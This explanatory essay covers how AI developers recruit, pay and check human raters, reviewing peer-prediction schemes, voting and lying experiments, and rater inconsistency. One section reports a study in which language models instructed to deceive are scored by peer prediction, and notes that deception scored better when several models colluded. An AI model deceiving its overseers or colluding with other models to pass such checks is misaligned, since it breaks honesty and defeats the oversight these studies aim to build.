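Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, picked raters that year mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot, according to Coyne. They banned a few people whose work was very poor but didn't filter by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels. Agreement filters would have worked against that plan, but idle and partisan raters are harder to detect without them.

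Less is public about how developers select raters now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined published documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, from five companies. Most explained how raters gave their judgments, but the documents gave few details about how the companies chose and trained raters, or how raters' backgrounds might have affected the labels. They therefore don't show how much the leading companies still choose raters for agreeing with their staff.

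Academic researchers often disclose more. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, researchers recruited eight raters and kept six after a 50-item qualification test. An independent expert later labelled 120 of the items they had rated, without seeing their labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of these items, and on 96.3% of those where the raters had been unanimous. A comparison made after the work is finished tests the majority's labels without giving raters a reason to guess what the expert thinks. But the expert's view of what counts as hate speech is also an opinion, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

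A company could limit its penalties to questions whose answers don't depend on its opinion, such as the standard dose of a drug or whether a piece of code runs. For questions about its policy, it could use staff answers as the answer key, provided the form asks what the policy requires. When a rater with a good record disagrees with the staff on a question of fact, the company could ask for reasons before penalizing the rater. If several such raters independently give the same reason, the company should probably correct its answer.

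## Can raters be paid for honesty when nobody knows the answer?

A company can't use gold questions to catch an oncologist who lies only about radiotherapy if it has no known answers on that subject. But other raters may have judged the same items, so the company can compare their labels and pay each rater according to how the labels relate. Simply paying for agreement backfires, because raters can agree without reading anything. More careful payment formulas, known as peer prediction, can make honesty a rater's best strategy when the other raters are honest. They are weaker when raters can find something easier to agree on than their honest judgments, and they were not designed for raters who want to change the chatbot.

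### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers about drug doses are fine, and a rater who reads an answer carefully judges it correctly 90% of the time. Two raters mark each answer "fine" or "faulty", and the company pays each of them a dollar if they match. Careful, honest raters match on 82% of answers (both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If both mark every answer "fine" without reading, they always match, so each earns an average of 18 cents more per answer and avoids the effort of reading.

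Even raters who enjoy the work may not label honestly here. Suppose a careful rater notices what looks like a fault. Because real faults are rare, it is as likely to be a false alarm as a real fault, and an honest colleague will mark the answer "faulty" half the time. The rater therefore earns the same on average from either label. If 95% of answers were fine, the colleague would mark this one "faulty" only 36% of the time, and the rater would earn more by not reporting the fault.

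### Subtracting the agreement that raters would get anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction that requires each rater to label several answers. In its simplest form, a rater gains a point for matching a colleague's label on an answer both judged, and loses a point if the rater's label on a second answer matches the colleague's label on a third. Labels on unrelated answers can match only because both raters use that label often, so the subtraction removes agreement that doesn't depend on the answer being judged.

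In the example, honest raters each tick "fine" on 82% of answers, so their labels on unrelated answers match with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or 70.5%. Their labels on a shared answer match 82% of the time, so they score 0.82 − 0.705, or about 0.115 points per answer. Raters who always tick "fine" score 0 because their labels always match, on shared and unrelated answers alike. Raters who toss a coin also score 0 on average, even if the coin is weighted to land on "fine" 90% of the time.

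If a share h of answers is fine and careful raters are right with probability p, honesty earns on average

2(2p − 1)² · h(1 − h).

This shrinks as faults become rarer. If reading an answer costs a rater 5 cents of effort, a point must be worth at least 43 cents when 10% of answers are faulty, and about $3.95 when 1% are. To keep pay from going negative, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point per answer, which would bring average pay per answer to about 48 cents at the 10% fault rate and $4 at the 1% rate.

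A rater only needs to believe that colleagues read carefully, report honestly and are right more often than not. Neither the rater nor the company has to know anyone's exact accuracy. The correction also makes it easier to report an unusual observation. Under simple agreement pay, a rater who notices a fault can expect to earn more by reporting it only if the colleague is more than 50% likely to do the same. Under the corrected score, the colleague only has to be more likely than usual to say "faulty", which here means more than 18%. But a urologist who spots a mistake that colleagues nearly always miss would still earn more by ticking "fine".

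Always ticking "fine" remains an equilibrium, since nobody can score above zero against colleagues whose labels ignore the answers. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to reverse their honest labels, and this pays as much as honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than careful honesty. They also show that if there is any chance that a trusted rater is among those judging each item, careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the company doesn't know who the trusted rater is. Their proofs assume that raters don't know whom the company will compare them with, and so can't collude.

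Luck also affects the scores. Over 100 answers, an honest rater's total would average 11.5 points and the total of a rater who always ticked "fine" would average zero, but chance would typically move either total by about five points. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several schemes on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX. They compared the schemes partly on this variability, which matters for fairness and to people who dislike risk.

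### Turning a label into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) introduced the original peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Each rater gives only a label. The company works out what that label implies about a colleague's label, treats this as the rater's forecast, and scores it against the label the colleague gives. The score comes from a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards honest forecasts, like the squared-error rule Hao and Duan used for drivers.

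An honest rater who finds an answer fine should expect an honest colleague to say "fine" with probability 89%. After noticing a fault, the figure is 50%. Let q be the forecast that goes with the rater's label, and let x be 1 if the colleague says "fine" and 0 otherwise. One proper score is 1 − (x − q)², which gives these payments:

| Rater's label | Colleague says "fine" | Colleague says "faulty" |
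|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| "Faulty" | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the other raters are honest, a rater who noticed a fault expects 0.75 from reporting it and 0.60 from hiding it. A rater who found nothing wrong expects 0.90 from answering "fine" and 0.75 from answering "faulty". Each rater therefore does best by answering honestly when the others do.

To build this table, the company has to know how common faults are and how accurate raters are, and the raters have to share those beliefs. Suppose the urologist notices a subtle fault but thinks a colleague has an 80% chance of saying "fine". Saying "fine" would earn the urologist 0.83, compared with 0.75 for reporting the fault. Reporting it earns more only if the urologist thinks the colleague has at least a 30% chance of reporting it too.

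Two uninformative equilibria also remain. If everyone always says "faulty", each rater earns 0.75, and a rater who switched to "fine" would earn 0.21. If everyone always says "fine", each earns 0.99, more than the average of 0.87 for honest raters. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, describe this as typical of the method, in which honesty is an equilibrium but usually not the best-paid one.

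### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes the need for the company to know what raters believe. Each rater gives a label and also predicts what share of raters will choose each label. A rater who chose label k scores

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

where x̄ⱼ is the share of raters who chose label j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for j, yⱼ is this rater's own prediction, and α is a positive number that the company sets. The term before the plus sign rewards a label that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The sum rewards accurate predictions and is at most zero.

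The formula relies on people's tendency to give a higher estimate of how many others noticed something if they noticed it themselves. In our example, raters who noticed a fault predict that 50% of the pool will say "faulty", and the others predict 11%. If the answer is faulty, 90% of a large pool will say so, but the average prediction will be only 43%. With natural logarithms, the label "faulty" then scores log(0.90/0.43), or 0.74, and "fine" scores −1.67. If the answer is fine, "faulty" scores −0.24 and "fine" scores 0.07. A rater who noticed a fault thinks the two cases equally likely, and so expects to score 0.25 by reporting it and −0.80 by hiding it.

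The raters must still share a prior belief and draw the same conclusions from the same observation, and each must expect the others to be honest. Prelec's proof also requires a very large number of raters, a serious obstacle when three people judge each answer. As Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, a later version works with small groups, but raters earn the most under it when they all give the same answer.

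If everyone tosses a coin and predicts an even split, every label scores zero, and this is also an equilibrium. Honest raters average 0.083 from the label term. When α is 1, however, the formula is zero-sum across the pool, so honest raters lose as much on their predictions as they gain on their labels, and they earn no more on average than people tossing coins. A company that wants to pay raters more for reading than for tossing coins should therefore keep α small. With α at 0.1, honest raters keep nine tenths of the 0.083.

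### Experts who want to look competent

Even experts on a fixed salary may prefer a safe answer, because they want a reputation for being right. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied this motive in *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006). In their model, an expert reports a private signal, and an evaluator later compares the report with the facts to judge how well informed the expert is. They found that the expert usually does better by not reporting the signal truthfully, so the report conveys only part of the expert's information.

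Suppose the company thinks the urologist is equally likely to be skilled, and right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. It asks whether anything in an answer looked wrong, and it will eventually learn whether the answer was fine, as 90% of answers are. The urologist, who is also unsure of their own skill, noticed a problem, but the answer is still 79% likely to be fine. If the company takes reports at face value, a report that proves right raises its estimate of the chance that the urologist is skilled from 50% to 64%, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 17%. On average, the urologist can expect that estimate to be 26% after mentioning the problem and 54% after keeping quiet. If the form only asked whether the answer was fine, an honest urologist would say yes and the evidence would be lost anyway, so the drift towards the expected answer does most harm when the company asks for more than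 a verdict.

On committees, experts who want to look competent don't always drift towards the expected answer. Gilat Levy found in 2007 that when a committee keeps individual votes secret, members who care about their reputations lean towards the decision that the voting rule already favours. For example, they vote against a reform more often if it needs a supermajority. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, in *On Committees of Experts* (2007), found that such members present a united front, because outsiders expect able people to reach the same conclusion. In their model, concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive, because a committee is unlikely to choose it unless its members' evidence agrees.

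A company that scores raters by agreement gives them a similar reason to hide differences. A urologist who is 95% sure of a fault that nobody else noticed gains by reporting it if the company will eventually learn the truth, but looks careless if the company only compares raters with one another.

### Trick or treat

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested how people behave when honesty is only one of several equilibria. Nearly 2,000 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, played in the main experiment. In the game's story, they were children who had visited a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets were M&M's, or type B, where 70% were. The rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid them based on everyone's claims. The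 instructions made clear that players could claim either kind and that the clown could not check.

In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds. A player earned $1.50 if they and a randomly chosen other player both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and 10 or 30 cents if their claims differed. It was an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, which was worth 91 cents a round. By the end, everyone was claiming M&M's in about 46% of games, and players had settled on honesty in only about 5%.

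The researchers then tried to make coordination less attractive. When both kinds of match paid $1.50, players in 36% of games settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. For groups of four, the researchers designed payments that either stopped unanimous claims from being an equilibrium or paid only 15 cents for them, compared with 50 cents for honesty. Few of these groups coordinated on the same claim, but none settled on honesty.

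Other players got a flat 90 cents a round, played alone and saw nobody else's claims. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, though they had nothing to gain from it. Peer prediction seems to have led people to look for a strategy when they would otherwise have reported what they saw.

The experiment is a hard test for peer prediction. Players could see their sweet without effort, so the payments could not help by making them try harder, whereas a rater may have to read a long answer. Players also stayed with the same group and saw a summary of the others' past claims, which made it easier to coordinate. Companies could avoid this by changing each rater's comparison partners and keeping labels private. The paper also cites a more encouraging survey, in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used the Bayesian truth serum.

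### Something easier to agree on

Raters who never communicate can still coordinate if they all notice the same irrelevant feature of an answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays by length, formatting or grammar, without reading them properly. Earlier proofs that honesty earns raters the most assumed that each person has only one signal about each item.

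Suppose raters mark the longer half of the chatbot's answers "fine" and the shorter half "faulty", and length is unrelated to quality. The table gives the average score per answer under each rule, without subtracting the effort of reading. The rules use different units, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Payment rule | Everyone reads and is honest | Everyone ticks "fine" | Everyone goes by length |
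|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Miller and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Truth serum, label term | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction deals with raters who always give the same label, but it pays raters who go by length more than four times as much as honest ones. Length varies from answer to answer, so the formula counts agreement about length as agreement about quality. The truth serum pays nothing for labeling by length, because every rater can predict the labels perfectly. But it too can fail when the shared cue is noisy. Suppose half the answers open confidently, and each rater's snap impression of the opening is right 90% of the time. Raters who reported only that impression would average 0.146 from the label term, compared with 0.083 for honest ones.

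Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this weakness affects any payment rule that uses only raters' reports, works with three or more people and doesn't require the company to know how their signals are distributed. If reading takes effort, then under any such rule there is some situation in which every rater would prefer that they all report a signal that takes little effort to get. This is because the payments depend only on whatever the raters report, and the same reports can come from either signal.

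One remedy is to have a trusted person judge a few randomly chosen answers. The company pays raters for those answers according to how their labels relate to the trusted person's, and pays a flat amount for the rest. The trusted person's judgments can contain errors, as long as careful raters match them better than lazy ones do.

The paper shows that a company needs to check at least as many answers if it uses peer prediction on the unchecked ones as it would if it paid a flat rate for them. Suppose reading costs 5 cents, a point is worth $10, and the trusted person is also right 90% of the time. Scored by Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, an honest rater earns $1.15 on a checked answer, and one who goes by length earns nothing. If the company pays a flat rate for unchecked answers, checking 4.3% of answers makes reading worthwhile, whatever the other raters do. If it instead uses the same formula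 to compare raters with one another on unchecked answers, raters who all go by length earn $5 on each, while honest raters earn $1.15. The company would then have to check 78% of answers before honest raters earned more than those who all go by length.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. The disagreement is partly about money, because Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that the company wants to limit checks and doesn't mind how much it pays. That assumption fits better when the reward is a student's grade than when it is a contractor's wage. At $1 a point, the company in the example would have to check 43% of answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that flat rewards with checks worked well over three years in a large university class, but teaching assistants could grade those essays reliably.

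The same paper describes how a company could also arrange its raters in layers. Trusted staff check only the top layer, and peer prediction compares each rater below with someone in the layer above. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, because each layer has honest people to match. The scheme requires every rater to know which layer they are in.

### When the raters are models

AI models can act as raters too. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a language model without known answers. Several models answer the same question in their own words. A separate model, the scorer, estimates how likely one model was to give the answer it gave, both before and after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer the scorer saw earns

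log P(other's answer | this answer) − log P(other's answer).

The model's score rises by log 2, about 0.69, if seeing the answer doubles the probability, and falls by the same amount if seeing it halves the probability. Miller and colleagues' method requires the company to know how raters' reports are related, but here the scorer estimates the relation from a few earlier questions and answers.

The researchers asked four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They instructed one copy to deceive. A model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. To test whether the scores could repair a dishonest model, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one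 with the higher peer-prediction score. They used the known answers only to measure the result.

This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the researchers had a model grade each answer from 1 to 10 and trained on those grades instead. Peer prediction with the tiny scorer did better than training on grades from the same tiny model or from one with 7 billion parameters. A convincing lie can easily get a high grade from a weak model. The scorer only has to measure whether an answer helps predict another model's answer, not whether it is right.

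Larger scorers sometimes did worse. In a separate test, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and the correctness of answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer, −0.04 with 3 billion parameters and −0.16 with 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter grader reached 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the negative ones mean that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The researchers recommend trying several scorers on questions with known answers, so a developer still needs some of those questions.

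The method also works better in some subjects than in others. Across topics, average scores rose with accuracy in biology (a correlation of 0.82) and physics (0.75), were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities (0.02), and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56).

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score, assuming that the models and the scorer share a prior. They also prove an approximate version for large, varied groups without a shared prior. Honesty here means giving the answer the model believes, so the theorem doesn't rule out a mistake that all the models share.

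It also covers only one model deceiving at a time. When four models answered and a 7-billion-parameter model scored them, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but deception scored better when two or three models were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, a model still gained on average by switching from deception to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive. The researchers call collusion an open problem. In most of these tests, the deceptive models were following instructions to lie, so their lies weren't chosen to get the best score. Small scorers could also detect deception by a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF.

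### Raters with a stake in the chatbot

Dasgupta and Ghosh count only a rater's pay and the cost of effort, but the oncologist also cares about what the chatbot will recommend.

A lone partisan is fairly easy to deter. Suppose the oncologist notices a fault in an answer that recommends radiotherapy, and the colleagues label honestly. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, marking the answer "fine" lowers the oncologist's score by 0.64 points on average. In the earlier example, one false label in a pool of 10,000 was worth 30 cents to the oncologist, so honesty is the better choice if a point is worth at least 47 cents. In a pool of 100, where a false label was worth $29, a point would have to be worth about $45. Unlike gold questions, comparing raters' labels with each other works even on radiotherapy answers that nobody at the company can judge.

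This deterrent depends on the other raters being honest. Suppose radiotherapy makes up a tenth of the items, and every rater but one is an oncologist who marks all radiotherapy answers "fine" but labels everything else honestly. The oncologists don't need to communicate, because they all want the same thing. At $1 a point, the remaining rater loses 32 cents by honestly reporting a fault in a radiotherapy answer, even if that rater has no stake in the outcome. The oncologists average 0.110 points per item, only slightly less than the 0.115 they would average if everyone were honest.

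The company could compare labels on radiotherapy answers only with one another. A rater who always says "fine" would then earn nothing on those answers. But an honest rater would also earn nothing if the colleague gave every radiotherapy answer the same label, so a rater with even a small stake in the chatbot would still report whatever served that stake. Pairing oncologists with urologists works if the urologists are honest. If the urologists mark every radiotherapy answer "faulty", an oncologist loses money by calling a good one "fine".

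## Do voters and raters behave as the models predict?

Rules and payments that keep raters honest are worth using only if raters would otherwise misreport. In experiments, voters often act as the theory of strategic voting predicts, but most seem unable to do the reasoning the theory assumes. Exaggerating to move an average takes much less thought, and people do it readily when they can see which way to push it. The evidence on actual raters shows carelessness and unsettled opinions much more clearly than deliberate misreporting.

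### Juries of three and six

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the claim that jurors will vote to convict against their own evidence when the verdict must be unanimous. Groups of three or six members decided by majority or unanimity, with or without a discussion first. Each member had private information pointing to one of two states, which stood for guilt and innocence.

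If signals are right 70% of the time and both errors are equally bad, the earlier formula for unanimous juries predicts that jurors with a signal of innocence will vote "guilty" 31% of the time on a jury of three and 65% of the time on a jury of six. Under majority rule, these jurors have no reason to vote "guilty".

Under unanimity, a large fraction of the subjects did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012) reports that they didn't do this under majority rule, and that Ali and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2008. In that later study, voting at the same time or in turn made little difference. The individual votes fit the theory better than the verdicts, which differed markedly from the equilibrium prediction.

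Voting against one's signal can help a group that must decide unanimously. With 70% accurate signals, six jurors who vote sincerely would convict only 12% of guilty defendants and would be right 56% of the time overall. In equilibrium, where jurors sometimes vote against their signals, they would be right 66% of the time. A company that releases an answer only if all six reviewers approve it might therefore withhold good answers if its reviewers vote sincerely.

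But a vote against one's own signal doesn't prove that the voter has thought about being pivotal. Esponda and Vespa point out that under unanimity a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, and some people may vote "guilty" because they don't want to make that decision alone. The experimenters also don't know what each subject expected the others to do, and almost any vote is a sensible response to some belief about the rest of the group.

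### Uninformed voters who step aside

Laboratory evidence supports the swing voter's curse. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2010) found that uninformed voters often abstained and left the decision to better-informed voters. When the group had a partisan lean, uninformed voters tended to vote the other way, partly offsetting it. Individuals differed, but turnout, winning margins and the quality of decisions closely followed the theory.

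*Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* repeated the experiment with more voters and got very similar results. Votes that are irrational under the theory were slightly more common in the larger elections, except in one treatment, where their share fell from 20% in small elections to 10% in large ones.

Uninformed people may abstain without working out the game theory. Esponda and Vespa cite Morton and Tyran's argument that leaving a decision to better-informed people is probably a social norm. Raters could follow the same norm, which would be convenient for a company, but it gives little guidance to a rater who is 65% accurate and doesn't know whether the other raters are specialists or beginners.

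The design of a ballot or rating form can also affect what people do. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro assume that people differ about which uses of a ballot are legitimate. In their pen-and-paper experiment, an explicit option to vote for nobody reduced the number of uninformed and invalid votes, whether voting was compulsory or voluntary. Similarly, some raters may see leaving an item blank as shirking but be willing to tick a box marked "not sure".

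### Most people don't imagine the tie

Esponda and Vespa tested whether people reason about being pivotal. To remove other sources of confusion, they had each subject vote alongside two computers, and the subject knew exactly how the computers would behave.

The computer picked a ball at random from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The two computer voters saw its colour, but the subject knew only how many balls of each colour were in the jar. If the ball was red, both computer voters voted "red". If it was blue, each voted "blue" with a probability that the subject knew, and otherwise voted "red". The subject won $2 if the majority named the right colour.

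The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. The subject should therefore always vote "blue", even if nine of the ten balls are red. The same reasoning would apply to a rater with two colleagues who never object to a correct answer but sometimes miss a fault, because the answer must be faulty if they disagree.

Only about 10% of subjects voted correctly from the first round onwards. By the fortieth of 45 rounds, 47% of those who saw the result of each round had worked out how to vote correctly, but only 19% of those who got no feedback had.

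Hints barely helped. When asked whether a vote could change the majority's choice if the ball was red, 62 of the 76 people who had not yet worked out the strategy answered correctly, but only five of the 76 then started to vote correctly. A full written explanation helped more, raising the share of correct voters from 28% to 57% among people without feedback and from 52% to 62% among those with it.

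Another 58 people could see the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% of them failed to infer that a split meant a blue ball. The researchers then asked those who had made the inference to advise someone who would have to vote without seeing the computers' votes. 79% gave bad advice, so most of them could not apply the same reasoning to a disagreement they had to imagine.

Mistakes in this game could make little difference to a subject's chance of winning. With seven red balls and computers that recognised a blue ball 90% of the time, a subject would win 99.7% of the time by voting "blue" and 94.3% by voting "red". But people also make mistakes when more is at stake. In Esponda and Vespa (2023), *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, one vote guaranteed $5 and the other won it 70% of the time, and 84.8% of subjects chose the worse vote.

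That share fell to 46% when the researchers asked people to choose a vote for the case in which it would matter. Just telling people that their vote mattered only in that case made no significant difference. So telling raters that their labels count only when others are split is unlikely to change much. This strengthens the case for having a third rater settle disagreements between two others.

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that in several variations of the jury game, many subjects voted as if they understood when they were pivotal, but in another variation subjects largely failed to do so. Ward suggests that people may find it harder to draw conclusions from others' votes when those voters' strategies are counterintuitive.

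### Simple voters are not always honest voters

Someone who never thinks about ties may just report what their own evidence suggests. Many of Esponda and Vespa's subjects did the equivalent by voting for the more common colour in the jar. Others voted for the colour the computers were more likely to choose, or mixed the two approaches. These approaches explained the votes of most subjects who failed to find the right strategy.

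Suppose the jar holds four red balls and six blue ones, and each computer recognises a blue ball only 10% of the time. Each computer then votes "red" 94% of the time. A person who copies them votes "red", although the ball is more likely to be blue and "blue" is the better strategic choice. A rater with the same habit would mark answers "fine" because colleagues usually do, without trying to influence the chatbot.

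Even a sincere vote can hide a rater's evidence. The urologist would have marked the answer "correct" after either signal, so the label wouldn't have shown which signal the urologist received. Even if raters don't think strategically, a company that wants their evidence would do better to ask them for a probability.

### Pushing an average is easier

When reports are averaged, people can report strategically without imagining a tie. Someone who wants a higher result only needs to notice that the average will be too low and that a higher report will raise it.

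In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) gave groups of five a fairly hard task of this kind: dividing a budget among three projects. They assigned each person a preferred division. Some groups used the average of the five proposals, while others used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to the budget.

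When proposals were averaged, people largely made the extreme proposals that theory predicts if the best strategy was easy to see, but did so less often if it was hard to identify. With three projects, a person may want more than the others do for one project and less for another, so it isn't always obvious which way to exaggerate.

The scaled median also allows manipulation, but the opportunities are much harder to spot. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to divide 100 units as 20, 20 and 60. If everyone is honest, the result is 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By proposing 35, 35 and 30, this person can get the division they want. They have to ask for less than they want for the third project so that it ends up with the right amount after scaling. In the experiment, some groups had a member who could have gained from this kind of manipulation if the others were honest, but nobody managed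 it.

People proposed what they wanted more often under the median than under the average, but they were still not especially honest. Those who couldn't affect the result often proposed something else. The median nevertheless produced significantly better results for the groups as a whole. A rule can therefore work fairly well even if people don't report honestly, but a developer who treats each report as evidence of what that person wants would still be misled.

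Outside the laboratory, people seem less inclined to exaggerate. In Puppe and Rollmann (2022), *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology voted on how to divide money between a bicycle repair shop and a campus garden, some under the average rule and others under the median rule. Strategic behaviour was much less common than laboratory experiments would suggest.

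Actual raters fall between these two groups. Like the students, they have preferences of their own, which may be weak, and they rarely know what everyone else has reported. But a contractor who scores answers for months has more time to notice that giving an answer high marks leads to more answers like it. Rating strategically is also easier for our oncologist, who has only one direction to push, than for a rater who wants answers to be more detailed, plainer and a little more cautious.

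### How much do people dislike lying?

People may also tell the truth when they know that lying would earn them more. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries, in which people could earn more by misreporting something. In a typical study, a person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting some numbers than others. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The result held when the payoff was 500 times as large and when people made up to 50 reports.

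If the payment equalled the number reported, honest people would earn 3.5 on average and people who always lied would earn 6. People who gave up three quarters of the possible gain from lying would earn about 4.1.

This supports the models in which a small dislike of lying keeps raters in a large pool honest. It also fits the peer-prediction experiment in which most people on flat pay told the truth.

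But limited lying can do harm if everyone lies in the same direction. Suppose the facts support immediate radiotherapy for 40 of every 100 men, and every rater is an oncologist who falsifies a quarter of the unfavourable labels. The labels would support it for 55 of every 100, which is exactly what our oncologist wants. Experiments with dice may also understate the temptation to lie, because an oncologist who believes radiotherapy is underused might think a slanted label helps patients.

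### The same rater and the same question

Much of what looks like misreporting may come from people who have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two public data sets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers called a person's scores for two similar items inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this standard, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

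The clearest cases of inconsistency are exact repeats, since items that are only similar can differ in ways that matter. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM of someone giving inconsistent scores to the same reply to the same prompt. In 25 of these, they judged that the content gave no basis for a stable preference. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, people could reasonably have judged the reply in more than one way. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer, which could seem balanced or evasive, about whether a celebrity was a good role model. Four cases looked like misreading or confusion about the task. These are the researchers' interpretations, since the raters didn't explain their scores.

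Wording also had a large effect on scores. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Scores for paired prompts that the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

Carelessness probably explains some of this, but the researchers say the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency between people. If raters with strong political views were producing the inconsistency, ideology should have helped to predict it. This result doesn't rule out partisan labelling, though, because a partisan who always slants their labels the same way would look consistent.

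The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores that were, on average, 13 points higher than those of the other half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent annotators, but the effect of filtering should be smaller. If both halves supplied equally many scores, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Filtering still reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

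Part of the link between consistency and severity could arise because someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency may therefore favour people who rate nearly everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

Raters who answer consistently can also disagree for honest reasons. As the same paper notes, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Showing them the same item twice would not reveal these different readings, because each rater could give the same answer both times. The company would have to ask how they understood the word, or define it more clearly.

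### Raters who pass the work to a model

Some paid workers have used a language model to do their work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers in their study used one when summarising medical abstracts. That is a poor guide to current rates among raters, because the models have improved greatly and writing a summary takes more effort than choosing between two answers. Contractors told Cox in 2026 about colleagues caught using AI, which shows that the practice continues, but they gave no rate.

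The damage depends on how many raters use the same model and how accurate it is. Suppose eleven raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, so the majority is right 92% of the time. If four of them instead submit the label given by one model, which is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because a single opinion now counts as four votes. If the model were right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 93% of the time, slightly more than the 92% without it.

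A urologist who pastes each question into a chatbot no longer tells the company what happened to former patients. The company loses the evidence it was paying for, though its measured accuracy could hold steady or even rise. This rater broke the rules only to save effort, not to steer the AI system.

### What strategic labelling would look like

None of these studies isolates strategic labelling. The closest to direct evidence is the sabotage described by Cox's anonymous contractor, who wanted to spoil the training, not to make the chatbot favour a particular treatment, party or product. People who organise to raise a favoured model in a public ranking more clearly want to influence the result, but their votes are not evidence of how paid raters label.

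Doctors and other professionals who train AI systems in their own fields are the raters most likely to have a stake in the result and the most likely to disagree sincerely. Radiation oncologists recommend radiotherapy to patients more often than urologists do, so if the two groups' labels showed the same gap, a developer could not tell whether the oncologists were slanting theirs.

Several kinds of rater can produce the same wrong-looking label, but they should respond differently to changes in the task.

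| Why the label looks wrong | If the rater sees the item again | If labels stop affecting the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The rater didn't read the answer | Label often changes, unless the rater always clicks the same box | No improvement |
| The rater has no settled opinion | Label often changes | Little change |
| The rater sincerely disagrees | Label usually stays the same | Little change |
| The rater wants to steer the chatbot | Label usually stays the same | Slant disappears |

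Only the last column separates sincere disagreement from strategic labelling. A company could test for strategic labelling by asking two randomly chosen groups, each with both oncologists and urologists, to label the same radiotherapy answers. It would tell one group that their labels would train the chatbot, and the other that it would use their labels only to study disagreement. It would have to keep that promise, because raters who doubted it might slant their labels anyway.

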